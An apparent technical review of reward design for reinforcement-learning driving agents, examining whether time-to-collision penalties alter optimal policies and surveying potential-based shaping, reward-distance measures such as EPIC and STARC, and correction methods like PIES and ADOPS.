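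The description of ASAP-PPO as creeping has a similar problem. Huang and colleagues infer it from an average collision speed of 0.04 km/h, but that average counts every step without a collision as zero, so it is weak evidence of how fast the car was going when it hit something. The car's average speed was also 18.7 km/h, which is too fast to be creeping.

Of the five, only VLM-SR's agent was clearly near-stationary. Its reward is dense, so the agent can earn it at many steps, not just at the end. The reward comes from a vision-language model, which measures how well an image of the scene matches a sentence describing the goal. If a parked car on a clear road matches the goal, the agent can keep earning reward without moving, and standing still could then be an optimal policy. It is less clear whether LORD's agent was near-stationary. It seldom crashed and didn't get far, which Huang and colleagues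 interpret as avoiding danger by suppressing movement, but its average speed doesn't suggest a parked car.

An agent can keep driving when trained with a dense safety signal. In DriveVLM-RL, the same kind of model estimates how safe the scene looks, and this estimate sets the target speed. A stationary car matches the target when the scene looks dangerous, but earns little or nothing when it looks safe. The reward multiplies this speed term by terms for lane position, heading and stability. The agent drove farther than any of the others. *DriveMind* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar product, in which any one term can bring the product to zero, and reports an average speed of 19.4 km/h and a route completion of 98%.

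### Do any of these experiments isolate the TTC term?

None of the experiments described here varies only the weight of a TTC term. The version of CaRL with added safety terms comes closest, but it differs from the original in three terms and in the amount of training. Kumar and colleagues tried different weights while designing their reward, then trained two algorithms with the same final set, so comparing those two agents doesn't show the effect of the TTC penalty.

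*Beyond Policy Support* compares three agents trained with the same network and data: one by imitation alone, one with the reward as well, and one with the reward and a constraint that keeps the car's behaviour compatible with the traffic around it. Across six nuPlan tests, adding the reward changed the average score by between −1.2 and +1.9 points. Adding the constraint then raised it by up to 3.3 points in five tests and lowered it by 0.4 in the sixth. The comparison switches on all of the reward's six factors and two subtracted penalties together, so it does not isolate the effect of the TTC terms. Those terms could have made the car safer while another term made it less safe, and the total score would not reveal it.

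## How can one tell whether a reward has changed the objective?

To tell whether a safety term has changed the objective, one needs the objective written down without the term. Published driving papers have seldom provided that. In an audit that first appeared in 2021, Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, all from 2017 to 2020 and most from leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They judged that 13 clearly used shaping, meaning that the reward encouraged a way of driving as well as measuring its results, and that another two arguably did. The shaping terms included two for distance to other vehicles and others for keeping to the centre of the lane, overtaking and not changing lanes.

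Knox and colleagues found shaping in 13 papers, including eight of the ten they studied closely. None of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed policy invariance. Only two acknowledged using shaping, and only one of those mentioned a drawback. Its racing cars missed the best line because the reward kept them in the middle of the track. Three of the eight reported returns. Most compared their agents by other measures, which makes it hard to tell whether frequent collisions came from poor learning or from a reward that didn't discourage them enough.

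Eight research groups also told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards. All eight had adjusted the terms or weights by trial and error until the agent drove acceptably. A reward tuned this way suits one algorithm and one length of training, and it may still favour a worse way of driving that the agent has not yet found.

### Comparing pairs of drives

The simplest test takes two drives that nearly everyone would rank the same way and checks whether the reward agrees. Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with a car that stays parked. For example, the 2017 paper that introduced CARLA rewards each metre of progress with 1 and, by their account, subtracts at most 0.00002 for collision damage. On a 1 km route, the car that crashes gets 500 for distance and 3 for gaining speed, and loses 2 for leaving its lane, for a total of 501. The parked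 car gets 0. Seven of the nine rewards that they could score ranked the crash higher. (In the tenth paper's task, a collision seems to be impossible.)

These returns are undiscounted, but nearly all the papers discounted rewards in training, so the ranking during training may have been somewhat different. A reward that fails on one pair is flawed, but one that passes could still fail on another.

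Finding which term is at fault also requires scoring the same pair with and without that term. One of the audited papers, *Learning hierarchical behavior and motion planning for autonomous driving* (Wang and colleagues, 2020), rewards distance from the nearest vehicle. Ten times a second, the agent earns 0.02 per metre of lengthways distance plus 0.1 per metre of sideways distance. An empty road counts as 20 metres lengthways and 3.5 metres sideways, which earns 7.5 per second, and reaching the goal earns 100. The reward also penalizes deviation from a desired speed, but the agent's own actions set that speed. The table applies the formula, as Knox and colleagues give it, to two drives along an empty 1 km route, each at its desired speed.

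| Speed | Return without the distance term | Return with it |
|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 99.6 | 549.6 |
| 30 km/h | 98.6 | 998.6 |

The distance term reverses the ranking because the slower car spends twice as long collecting it. Discounting at the paper's rate of 0.99 per second doesn't change that. But this reward fails the crash test because of its penalty for being below the desired speed, not because of the distance term. Knox and colleagues put the return at 175 for crashing halfway and −3,711 for staying parked with the desired speed left at 60 km/h. Without the distance term, the figures would be about −50 and −6,411, so crashing would still rank higher.

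### How much crash risk does the reward accept?

A reward can rank parking above a certain crash and still accept far too much risk. To measure this, Knox and colleagues find the point at which driving and parking have the same expected return. If a parked car returns G₀, a successful drive G₊ and a crash halfway G₋, that point comes at

(G₀ − G₋) / (G₊ − G₀)

successful drives per crash. They then convert this to kilometres, counting half a route for the drive that crashes. The table shows the two rewards that passed the pair test. The first comes from a 2018 paper on turning at intersections with blocked views, and the second from LeTS-Drive, a 2019 system for driving through crowds.

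| Reward | Crash | Parked | Success | Successes per crash | Route | Distance per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | 5.1 | 0.02 km | 0.11 km |
| LeTS-Drive | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 | 25.1 | 0.04 km | 1.02 km |

(Knox and colleagues print −515.71 for the LeTS-Drive crash, which leaves the car's speed out of the penalty. Their final figure of 1.02 km matches −2,342.)

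For comparison, they estimated how often drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 crash by multiplying that age group's rate of police-reported crashes by 37. Under LeTS-Drive's reward, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as that and still be acceptable. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than the drunk teenagers', although one was for a racing video game, where the standard hardly applies. Police reports also miss minor collisions that a simulator would count, which exaggerates the gap, but surely not by a factor of 2,000.

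The distances depend on assumptions about the parked car. LeTS-Drive subtracts 0.1 every tenth of a second, and Knox and colleagues assume the parked car waits for the full 120-second limit. With a 60-second limit, parking would return −60, and the required distance per crash would rise from 1.02 km to 3.2 km.

The same calculation can show the effect of a time-to-collision (TTC) penalty. Suppose a designer adds a penalty of 0.1 per step to the intersection reward, and both the successful drive and the crash include ten steps of low TTC. Each loses 1, so the car now needs 10.1/0.8, or about 12.6, successful drives per crash to match the return from parking, up from 5.1. With a penalty of 0.18 per step, a successful drive would return −1, the same as parking, so driving would have no advantage even if the car never crashed.

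If the three drives start in the same state, a potential-based term subtracts the same starting potential from all three returns. Both differences in the formula stay the same, and so does the accepted crash risk. A term that changes the accepted crash risk for such drives is therefore not potential-based.

### A procedure for a TTC term

The first step is to write the true reward separately from the TTC term, as Knox and colleagues recommend for shaping in general. In the earlier merging example, the true reward was −1 per second and −1,000 for a crash. The true reward is the baseline for judging whether the objective has changed, but it may itself be wrong, so the pair and crash-risk tests should be run on it too.

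Next, the designer logs the true return and the exposure (the unweighted penalty) in separate columns for every drive. The return at any weight w can then be calculated without new drives, as the true return minus w times the exposure. Suppose that w is 4 per second and that an agent in the merging example switches from merging at once to waiting. Its return with the penalty rises from −73 to −70.5, while its true return falls from −61 to −70.5, so the two objectives rank these two policies differently. If both returns rise, that is weak evidence that the objectives rank policies the same way, because almost everything improves early in training.

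Next, the designer trains agents at a weight of zero and at several larger weights, with several random seeds each, and compares their true returns. In theory, raising the weight cannot increase the best policy's true return or its exposure. If an agent trained with the penalty has a reliably higher true return than one trained without it, the agent without the penalty had not found its best policy, and the penalty probably helped with learning. If the true return falls, the penalty may have moved the optimum, or training may have gone worse. Random variation is a serious obstacle to this comparison. The five small-batch CaRL runs described earlier had a standard deviation of 11 points. With that much spread and five runs per weight, a difference of less than about 14 points could easily be chance.

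A designer can also use the trained policies to estimate the threshold weight, which is the smallest ratio of true return lost to exposure avoided. The estimate is too high if the sweep misses the policy with the smallest ratio. In the merging example, a designer who overlooked the gentle merge would calculate 3.17 instead of 1.4. The estimate also assumes that the agent trained without the penalty is optimal.

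Because crashes are rare, measuring the ratio takes many drives. Merging at once leads to 1 crash per 1,000 drives and merging gently to 0.8, and each crash subtracts 1,000 from the return. The true returns of the two policies differ by only 2.8. Estimating that difference with a standard error of 10% would take about 23,000 drives with each policy, even if only the crashes were random. Replaying the same traffic for both policies could reduce that number.

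The last step solves a small traffic model exactly, without training or sampling. For a car following a leader, gaps from 0 to 60 metres and speeds from 0 to 20 m/s for each car, all in whole numbers, give 26,901 states. In each state, the following car can choose from seven whole-number accelerations between −4 and +2 m/s². The designer must also specify how likely the leader is to brake or speed up in each state. Value iteration, a standard method, starts with a guess at the value of every state and repeatedly applies the Bellman equation to all of them. With γ = 0.99, about 1,400 rounds reduce the error by a factor of a million, which takes little time on an ordinary computer.

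The designer computes the optimal actions in every state, including ties, with and without the time-to-collision (TTC) term, and compares the results. If they match everywhere, the term preserves the optimal policies in this model from any starting state. If they differ only in states that a good driver never reaches, the term is harmless for ordinary drives. By repeating the calculation at different weights, the designer can find the weight at which the term starts to change the optimal policies, as precisely as the designer likes.

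The result holds only for the model, and a real leader may brake in ways the designer left out. Rounding can also distort the answer. With steps of one second, the gap always changes by a whole number of metres. With steps of 0.1 seconds, a car closing at 4 m/s would gain 0.4 metres per step, which rounds to zero, so the gap in the model would never shrink. A designer who wants shorter steps needs a finer grid, and therefore many more states.

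When the question is only whether a term is potential-based, the loop test is quicker than any of this.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Some researchers have tried to reduce the comparison to one number that requires no training. Subtracting one reward from the other won't work, because a harmless potential-based term would show up as a difference. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, removed such terms first. They called their measure EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It replaces each reward R(s, a, s′) with

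R(s, a, s′) + γM(s′) − M(s) − γM̄,

where M(s) is the average reward for jumping from s to a randomly drawn state with a randomly drawn action, and M̄ is the average of M over all states.

A model with two states, high and low TTC, shows how this works. Let them be equally likely, with potentials of 1 and 0.5, and let γ be 0.9. Moving from high to low adds 0.45 − 1 = −0.55 to the reward. The averages are M(low) = 0.175, M(high) = −0.325 and M̄ = −0.075, so the formula gives

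−0.55 + 0.1575 + 0.325 + 0.0675 = 0.

The potential-based term has vanished. If it is replaced with a penalty of 1 for every arrival in the low state, all the averages are −0.5. The formula then gives −0.5 for arriving in the low state and +0.5 for arriving in the high one, preserving the difference of 1 between them.

EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two treated rewards over a sample of transitions and defines the distance as √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only by potential-based shaping and a positive scale factor, and 1 for exact opposites.

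If the sample covers every transition, a distance of zero guarantees the same optimal policies, but a positive distance doesn't show that they differ. For example, if a treated TTC penalty is uncorrelated with the treated true reward and has half its standard deviation, the distance is about 0.23, even when the best policy never incurs the penalty. The distance grows smoothly as the weight increases, including at the threshold weight.

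Gleave and colleagues did prove a limit on the harm. The true return lost by optimizing the wrong reward is at most

16K‖r‖D / (1 − γ),

where D is the distance, ‖r‖ is the overall size of the true reward, and K is at least 1 and grows when the sample under-represents transitions that the optimal policies make. At γ = 0.99 and a distance of 0.2, the limit is at least 320 times ‖r‖. A constant reward of that size, collected forever, adds up to only 100 times ‖r‖, so for a typical TTC penalty the guarantee says very little.

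The measured distance between two rewards also depends on which transitions are sampled. Gleave and colleagues built a reward that matched the true one except near a rarely visited place, where it was higher than at the real goal. Agents trained on it did badly. Its distance from the true reward was 0.017 on transitions from random actions, under 0.001 on an expert's, and about 0.4 on a mixture of the two. Similarly, a TTC penalty applies only in moments that careful drivers mostly avoid, so recordings of careful driving could make even a heavy penalty look negligible.

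EPIC also averages over impossible jumps, such as a car moving 50 metres in one step. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, used a model of the environment to restrict the averages to roughly possible moves. They tested their measure, DARD, on an agent that has to reach a goal among bouncing balls, a task they likened to driving. One test reward was equivalent to the true one on possible moves and random on impossible ones. Its distance from the true reward was 0.64 under EPIC and zero under DARD. But Wulfe and colleagues found that DARD works poorly when all the moves available at a given moment earn nearly the same reward, as happens with short steps and smooth rewards. Many TTC terms fit this description. For example, at a gap of 20 metres and a closing speed of 5 m/s, the hardest braking and the hardest acceleration in Kumar and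 colleagues' set-up lead to TTCs of 4.1 and 3.9 seconds one step later.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) goes further when the environment is known. Its distances are zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and they give both lower and upper bounds on the worst-case loss. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation between distance and loss was 0.86 for STARC and 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD. But in a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between two equivalent rewards was 0.90 instead of 0 because of sampling noise, while the estimate for a reward that wasn't equivalent was 1.26. Such an estimate can rank candidate rewards, but it can't certify that a TTC term is harmless. The measure is also stricter than policy invariance, since it counts any change in the ranking of poor policies.

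All three measures also take the true reward as given, so they cannot detect any flaws in it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tested methods in which language models write rewards for simulated robots and revise them after seeing the results. On the walking and crawling tasks, scripted robots that hopped along facing backwards or rocked in place earned about as much of the benchmark's own reward as the best trained agents.

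### Comparing the reward with people's rankings

The trajectory alignment coefficient avoids that problem by comparing a reward with a person's judgement. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) ask someone to rank the two drives in each pair, then count the pairs that the reward ranks the same way. Without ties, the coefficient is the number of agreements minus disagreements, divided by the number of pairs. It runs from −1 to 1.

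Their example is a driving task in which success returns 10, parking 0 and a crash −50. A fourth option succeeds 90% of the time and crashes otherwise, for an expected return of 4. The reward ranks this gamble above parking, whereas a person would probably prefer to park. The two rankings disagree on one of the six pairs of options, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Knox and colleagues' calculation would reveal the same fault by showing that five successes offset one crash under this reward.

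The coefficient can also compare two rewards. In the merging example, the true reward ranks merging immediately first, the gentle merge second and waiting last. A TTC penalty of 1 per second keeps that order, so the coefficient is 1. A weight of 2 reverses one of the three pairs and lowers the coefficient to 0.33, while a weight of 4 reverses two pairs and lowers it to −0.33. Muslimani and colleagues proved that potential-based shaping never affects the coefficient over an infinite horizon if the drives in each pair have the same distribution of starting states.

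A rank correlation of 1 shows only that the two rewards order the sampled drives the same way. A lower value doesn't show whether the best policy changed, because the rewards may disagree only about which of two bad drives is worse. To find out, the designer has to check which pairs of drives switched order.

Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between two rewards for a small grid task. They picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the formulas and 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficient. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) then had 11 practitioners tune eight reward weights for landing a simulated spacecraft. Agents trained on the resulting rewards reached the landing pad 63% of the time if the designer had seen the coefficient and 20% otherwise. With five or six people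 in each group and standard errors of nearly 20 percentage points, the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

The 2026 paper also applies the method to driving, in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. A program learned some of the reward's weights by maximizing a smooth version of the coefficient, rather than using the coefficient to score a finished reward. Given 118 comparisons that favoured timid driving, the program raised the average penalty weight for collisions from the game's default of 0.5 to 2.4 and cut the bonus for overtaking to zero. The resulting cars collided less, attempted fewer overtakes and finished further back than cars trained on the default reward. The learned weights covered progress, overtaking and collisions, but not TTC or following distance.

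The papers that introduced EPIC, DARD and STARC tested them on grids, random environments and simple simulated bodies, and Wulfe and colleagues mention driving only as a future use. Other methods have since used EPIC as a component. *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024), for instance, uses it during training to control how far apart learned rewards are, not to check whether an added safety term has changed an existing reward.

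## How can a designer restore invariance?

A designer who wants a TTC term only as a learning aid can usually keep the TTC reading and change the formula that uses it. Knox and colleagues treat shaping as safe if its designers follow a method guaranteed to preserve optimal policies or have a persuasive argument that the shaping is harmless. The simplest guaranteed method is to turn the penalty into a potential.

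### A potential built from TTC

Let Φ = −10 × max(0, 1 − TTC/4 s), and let Φ = 0 whenever the gap is not closing. The potential is 0 at a TTC of 4 seconds or more and falls to −10 at contact. TTC grows without limit as the closing speed approaches zero, so the potential returns to 0 before the gap stops closing and doesn't jump when it does.

The table shows a car whose TTC falls from 4 seconds to 2 and then recovers. TTC changes by one second per step to keep the table short. The last column shows a direct penalty of the same size, which the agent receives when it enters each state.

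| TTC | Φ | Shaping reward, γ = 1 | Shaping reward, γ = 0.99 | Direct penalty, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 → 3 s | 0 → −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.475 | −2.5 |
| 3 → 2 s | −2.5 → −5 | −2.5 | −2.45 | −5 |
| 2 → 3 s | −5 → −2.5 | +2.5 | +2.525 | −2.5 |
| 3 → 4 s | −2.5 → 0 | +2.5 | +2.5 | 0 |
| Discounted total | | 0 | 0 | −10 |

Without discounting, the conversion amounts to applying the direct penalty and returning it one step later. For example, when TTC reaches 2 seconds, the agent loses 5 and gets back the 2.5 it lost the step before.

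In the merging example, suppose that no gap is closing when the drive starts and that the potential is zero once the drive ends, even if it ends in a crash. Merging now then returns −61, merging gently −63.8 and waiting −70.5, however much the designer scales the potential, so merging now is always best. With a direct penalty of 4 per second, merging gently was best.

The factor of 10 still affects learning, because the ideal potential is the best expected return from each state. If the penalty for a crash is 1,000, a potential of −5 at a TTC of 2 seconds is about right when one in 200 such states leads to a crash. If a competent driver nearly always recovers from that state, a smaller factor would work better.

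### When another car cuts in

If a car cuts in 10 metres ahead on a clear road, travelling 5 m/s slower than the agent, TTC suddenly drops to 2 seconds. With γ = 0.99, the agent loses 4.95 in that step, whatever action it took, and recovers the loss as it brakes and drops back. The guarantee still holds because the shaping terms cancel even when the potential jumps.

Shaping makes the reward for a single step noisier. If an agent acts ten times a second and encounters a cut-in like this about once every 100 seconds, the cut-ins alone give the shaping reward a standard deviation of about 0.16 per step. This noise doesn't affect an agent that evaluates its actions by the total reward of complete drives, since shaping shifts those totals by a constant. Q-learning updates from single steps, but once the agent has learned the shaped values, the value of the state after the cut-in is 5 higher than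 without shaping. After discounting, that exactly offsets the loss of 4.95.

The noise is therefore mainly a problem early in training, though some of it probably remains because a neural network never learns these offsets perfectly.

### Advice about particular actions

Some safety advice concerns what to do rather than where to be, such as "brake when TTC is low". In 2003, Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan extended potentials to cover actions:

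F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a),

where a′ is the action that the agent takes next. The terms cancel as before, but they leave a shift that depends on the action:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a).

The agent must therefore add the potential back when it chooses, and take the action with the highest Q′(s, a) + Φ(s, a).

Without this correction, the advice can discourage the action it was meant to encourage. Suppose braking is worth 11 and holding speed 10, and the designer encourages braking by giving it a potential of 2. After training, the shaped Q-values are 9 for braking and 10 for holding speed, so an agent that compares them directly will hold speed. Adding the potential back restores the values to 11 and 10. It also lets the advice guide the agent at the start of training, when both estimates are zero and only the potential favours braking.

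The correction requires Q-values. PPO, which was used to train CaRL and Roach, adjusts action probabilities directly, so there is no obvious place to add the potential back.

Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues describe another difficulty in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*. Without discounting, if a designer gives braking a potential of 1 in two successive states, an agent that brakes in both receives a shaping reward of 1 − 1 = 0 for the first step, so it gets no reward for following the advice. They wanted to let designers specify the shaping reward directly and have a program work out the potential.

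### The 2015 conversion and its flaw

Their method, published in 2015, accepts any extra reward R†, which could be a TTC penalty. While the agent learns Q-values, the program learns a second table Φ with this update after each step:

Φ(s, a) ← Φ(s, a) + β[−R†(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)],

where β is a learning rate. If R† is a TTC penalty, Φ is a running estimate of the penalties that the agent will collect from this point on. The agent receives the shaping reward γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), with the newer estimate in the first term and the older one in the second. Once the estimates settle, this reward equals R† on average. For that to happen, Φ has to learn much faster than Q, so the ratio of Q's learning rate to β must shrink towards zero.

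Harutyunyan and colleagues also concluded that if Φ starts at zero everywhere, the agent can compare its shaped Q-values without correcting them. They tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with an extra reward for moving right or down, towards the goal. An agent that received this reward directly got worse over time because it found a loop where it could keep collecting the extra reward. With the conversion, the agent learned faster than it did with no extra reward. They also trained agents to balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 10,000 steps, with the discount factor tuned separately for each method. By the end of training, agents balanced the pole for an average of 9,982 steps with the conversion, 9,511 with the direct reward and 5,115 with neither.

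The claim that no correction is needed was wrong. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, traced the error to the sum of the shaping terms. The 2015 proof adds them from the agent's first step, which leaves the starting potential, Φ₀. But an agent choosing an action at time t needs the sum from t onwards, which leaves the current potential, Φₜ, which is no longer zero.

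If the shaping reward equals the TTC penalty on average, the agent is in effect training on the penalized reward, and its uncorrected Q-values will rank actions by their return under that reward.

Behboudian and colleagues confirmed this on a 2-by-2 grid with bad advice, an extra reward for moving away from the goal. The 2015 method never settled on the best route, even with more exploration. Choosing the action with the highest Q′(s, a) + Φₜ(s, a) fixed that. But when they switched to good advice, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. The correction uses the latest value of Φ, while the Q-values still reflect older ones. With a positive extra reward, Φ becomes more negative during training, so the correction subtracts more than the agent has gained and discourages the recommended actions. A TTC penalty reverses the signs, so the correction would presumably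 favour low TTC for a while.

### Fading the term out

Behboudian and colleagues' alternative, policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the reward alone. The agent learns Q from the true reward only and learns Φ separately with the 2015 update. It then takes the action with the highest

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a),

where ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero. From then on the safety term has no influence. The agent can still reach the optimal policy if enough training remains and it continues to explore.

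With a TTC penalty, ξ works like a shrinking penalty weight. If the designer starts the weight at 8 per second in the merging example, the agent should wait at first, switch to merging gently once the effective weight falls below 6.7, and switch to merging now once it falls below 1.4.

On the small grid, PIES found the best route despite the bad advice. With good advice, it learned faster than an unshaped agent on the 20-by-20 grid and in the pole-balancing task. But Behboudian and colleagues tuned C to the quality of the advice. On the small grid, they faded bad advice out over 5 episodes and good advice over 50. A designer who doesn't know how good a TTC term is would have to guess C.

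Fading did worse in a harder test. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tested it on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which points are so rare that agents usually need a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. They faded the bonus itself, a method that doesn't require Q-values, so that it reached zero halfway through training. The agent did well early on, but its score dropped as the bonus approached zero and never recovered. Fading a TTC term might cause the same problem if the agent still needs the term late in training, for instance because dangerous situations are rare.

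### Correcting the term only where it changes a choice

The method that Forbes and colleagues propose, called ADOPS, keeps the extra reward throughout training and adjusts it only when it would change which actions look good. It needs separate estimates of the true return and of the extra return. Let V be the current policy's expected true return from state s, and Q the expected true return if the agent first takes action a. Let W be the expected extra return from a state, and F the extra reward for this step. The program calculates

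D = V − Q + W(s) − γW(s′) − F

and adds a correction to F:

- If Q < V, the correction is min(0, D − ε), where ε is a tiny positive number.
- If Q ≥ V, the correction is max(0, D).

Adding the extra reward to the true reward therefore does not change whether an action is worse than the current policy.

Suppose the current policy has an expected true return of 10 and will incur 4 in TTC penalties, for a total of 6. Braking has a true return of 9 and incurs no penalties, so it scores higher under the penalized reward. Here D is 10 − 9 − 4 = −3, and the correction lowers the reward for braking by slightly more than 3, bringing its total just below 6. If braking had a true return of only 5, it would already score lower than the current policy, and ADOPS would change nothing. ADOPS can therefore leave a harmless TTC penalty in place even if it isn't potential-based.

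The proof assumes that the estimates are exact and that the training algorithm doesn't settle on a policy that could be clearly improved by changing one action in one state. Early in training the estimates are poor, so Forbes and colleagues also tried phasing the corrections in gradually. In 20 runs of Montezuma's Revenge, this version scored significantly higher than the uncorrected bonus (p = 0.038), and both this version and the basic one clearly beat PIES. One game is weak evidence for driving, but a driving agent could meet the main practical requirement by training one network to predict the true return and another to predict future TTC penalties.

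A designer who does not need a guarantee of optimality could let a program learn the weight instead. In *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020) multiply the extra reward by a weight that can differ for every state and action. The agent trains on the combined reward, while the program adjusts the weights to increase the agent's true return. In simulated control tasks, the program learned to ignore harmful extra rewards and sometimes reversed their sign. But it can only approximate how changing the weights affects the policy, so the final policy is not guaranteed to be optimal for the true reward.

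### What conversion does to learning speed

Even the ideal potential can help very little if the agent's initial Q-values are wrong. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) gave an agent on a 25-by-25 grid the optimal expected return as its potential. The agent quickly learned the route when its initial Q-values were 0.01, but had not learned it after 100,000 steps when they were 1 or −1.

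In Q-learning, the first update to an action raises its Q-value only if the reward, including shaping, is greater than (1 − γ) times the initial value. Müller and Kudenko therefore shift the potential of every non-terminal state by b/(γ − 1), which adds b to the reward for every step that doesn't end the task. They set

b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r,

where Q₀ is the initial Q-value and r is the usual reward per step. For a driving agent with a time penalty of 0.1 per step, initial values of zero and γ = 0.99, b is 0.1 and the designer subtracts 10 from every non-terminal potential. An uneventful step then earns 0 instead of −0.1, so the agent doesn't start to avoid an action merely because it has tried it.

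In further grid experiments with a reward only at the goal, the agent found the best route within 250,000 steps only when b matched the initial values. With a penalty of 1 per step, the matching shift worked in some runs, but in others the agent got stuck returning to places where an earlier episode had run out of time. The shift also helped a neural-network agent learn to drive an underpowered car out of a valley. That task also had a penalty of 1 per step, and b = 1 gave the best policies.

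The same paper shows that small changes in a potential can produce a reward with the wrong sign. With the TTC potential at −5 and γ = 0.99, an agent that holds TTC at 2 seconds receives +0.05 per step. The reward stays positive if TTC falls by less than 0.02 seconds in a step. At constant speeds TTC falls by 0.1 seconds every 0.1 seconds, so an ordinary approach is correctly penalized. The agent receives the misleading reward when it brakes just enough to keep TTC almost constant.

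The closest comparison to a typical driving reward comes from a simulated humanoid robot learning to run. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues tested three common extra rewards, for staying upright, keeping the body at a set height and moving the legs symmetrically. They trained the robot ten times with these as direct rewards, ten times with them as potentials and ten times without them. The potentials gave only marginally faster learning and a marginally higher return on the original reward. Runs with potentials were also more consistent, with a variance of 0.95, compared with 1.9 for direct rewards and 2.0 for no extra rewards.

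The larger benefit was in tuning. When Jeon and colleagues varied the weights from a tenth to ten times their tuned values, performance changed far less with potentials than with direct rewards. The robot also followed the extra rewards less closely with potentials. Its average height while running was 0.639 metres with the potential and 0.596 metres with the direct reward, against a target of 0.60 metres. A designer who converts a distance term to a potential should likewise expect the car to follow that term less closely.

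Jeon and colleagues left the discount out of the shaping term because including it made training unstable. They acknowledge that this technically gives up policy invariance. For the TTC potential, leaving out γ = 0.99 has the same effect as using the correct shaping term and adding a direct penalty of 1% of the potential's size at every step.

Potentials seem to help more when the true reward is sparse. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) trained simulated robot arms that were rewarded only once an object was in its goal position. A small vision-language model picked the image it judged closer to the goal from each pair, and a program built a potential from these choices and updated it during training. In all five main tasks, agents learned faster with the potential than with the sparse reward alone. When the researchers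 instead added a reward learned from such choices directly, it hindered good policies in three of the five tasks. In a separate door-opening test, they deliberately corrupted the choices. Mostly wrong choices tended to slow early learning, but the agents still improved their true return, even when every choice was wrong.

Driving rewards that give credit for progress at every step are more like the humanoid's reward, so a TTC potential seems unlikely to speed up learning much overall. But crashes are rare, and the potential could still help the agent learn about them sooner.

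Forbes and colleagues got less encouraging results in Montezuma's Revenge, where they tested methods that give the agent a bonus and subtract it later. Subtracting all the bonuses at the end of an episode failed completely, because discounting makes the final correction enormous. On a one-minute drive with ten steps per second and γ = 0.99, offsetting a penalty of 1 at the start would require a reward of more than 400 at the end. Subtracting each bonus one step later worked best of the delays they tried, but the agents still scored significantly lower than with the plain bonus. For a TTC penalty, a one-step correction is essentially the TTC potential. A novelty bonus differs from a TTC penalty, however, because it encourages exploration and fades as places become familiar.

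### Is the signal too weak at ten decisions a second?

In *Hybrid Differential Reward*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object that differences in potential are too small to guide a car that makes a decision every 0.1 seconds. In that time, accelerating at 1 m/s² instead of holding speed moves the car only 0.005 metres further. A potential based on position therefore barely changes, and the agent can't easily distinguish the change from random variation in its rewards.

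The objection is weaker for TTC, which depends on speed as well as position. For a car 10 metres behind its leader and closing at 5 m/s, TTC after 0.1 seconds is 1.90 seconds if the car holds its speed and 1.94 if it brakes at 1 m/s². With the potential above, the two actions differ by about 0.10 in reward. A direct penalty on the same scale would give the same difference, apart from the factor of γ, because both actions share the starting state's potential. The direct penalty has an advantage only over later steps, when the lower closing speed keeps reducing the penalty.

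Potential-based shaping gives the agent some information earlier but leaves the long-run difference between two actions unchanged. This difference is often tiny when an action lasts only 0.1 seconds, and Han and colleagues are right that potential-based shaping can't increase it. Other shaping terms can, but this can also change the best policy.

Scaling up the potential would increase the immediate difference, and the theorem allows it. But the jumps from cut-ins would grow by the same factor, and a cut-in that takes TTC from 4 seconds to 2 already changes the potential by 50 times as much as the choice to brake. Letting each decision last longer is another option. If the car in the example keeps to one action for a full second, the difference in potential rises to about 0.9, at the cost of slower reactions. *Decentralized Cooperative Planning for Automated Vehicles with Hierarchical Monte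 Carlo Tree Search* (2018) gives the shaping term for decisions that last τ steps:

F = γ^τ Φ(state after τ steps) − Φ(current state).

The humanoid experiment also counts against the strongest version of the objection. The robot made 100 decisions a second, ten times as many as the cars, and without extra rewards it learned to run with its legs turned inward. The potentials corrected this gait, so the agent evidently detected the signal. The signal may still have been weak, because the potentials had little effect on learning speed.

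### Has anyone tested these methods with TTC?

No experiment described here trains a driving agent with a TTC potential or applies one of the other conversions to a TTC penalty. The driving studies that use potentials base them on other quantities. The 2018 planner uses the desired speed and lane. Han and colleagues use progress towards a goal and position relative to the target lane, and add their TTC penalty directly, outside the potential.

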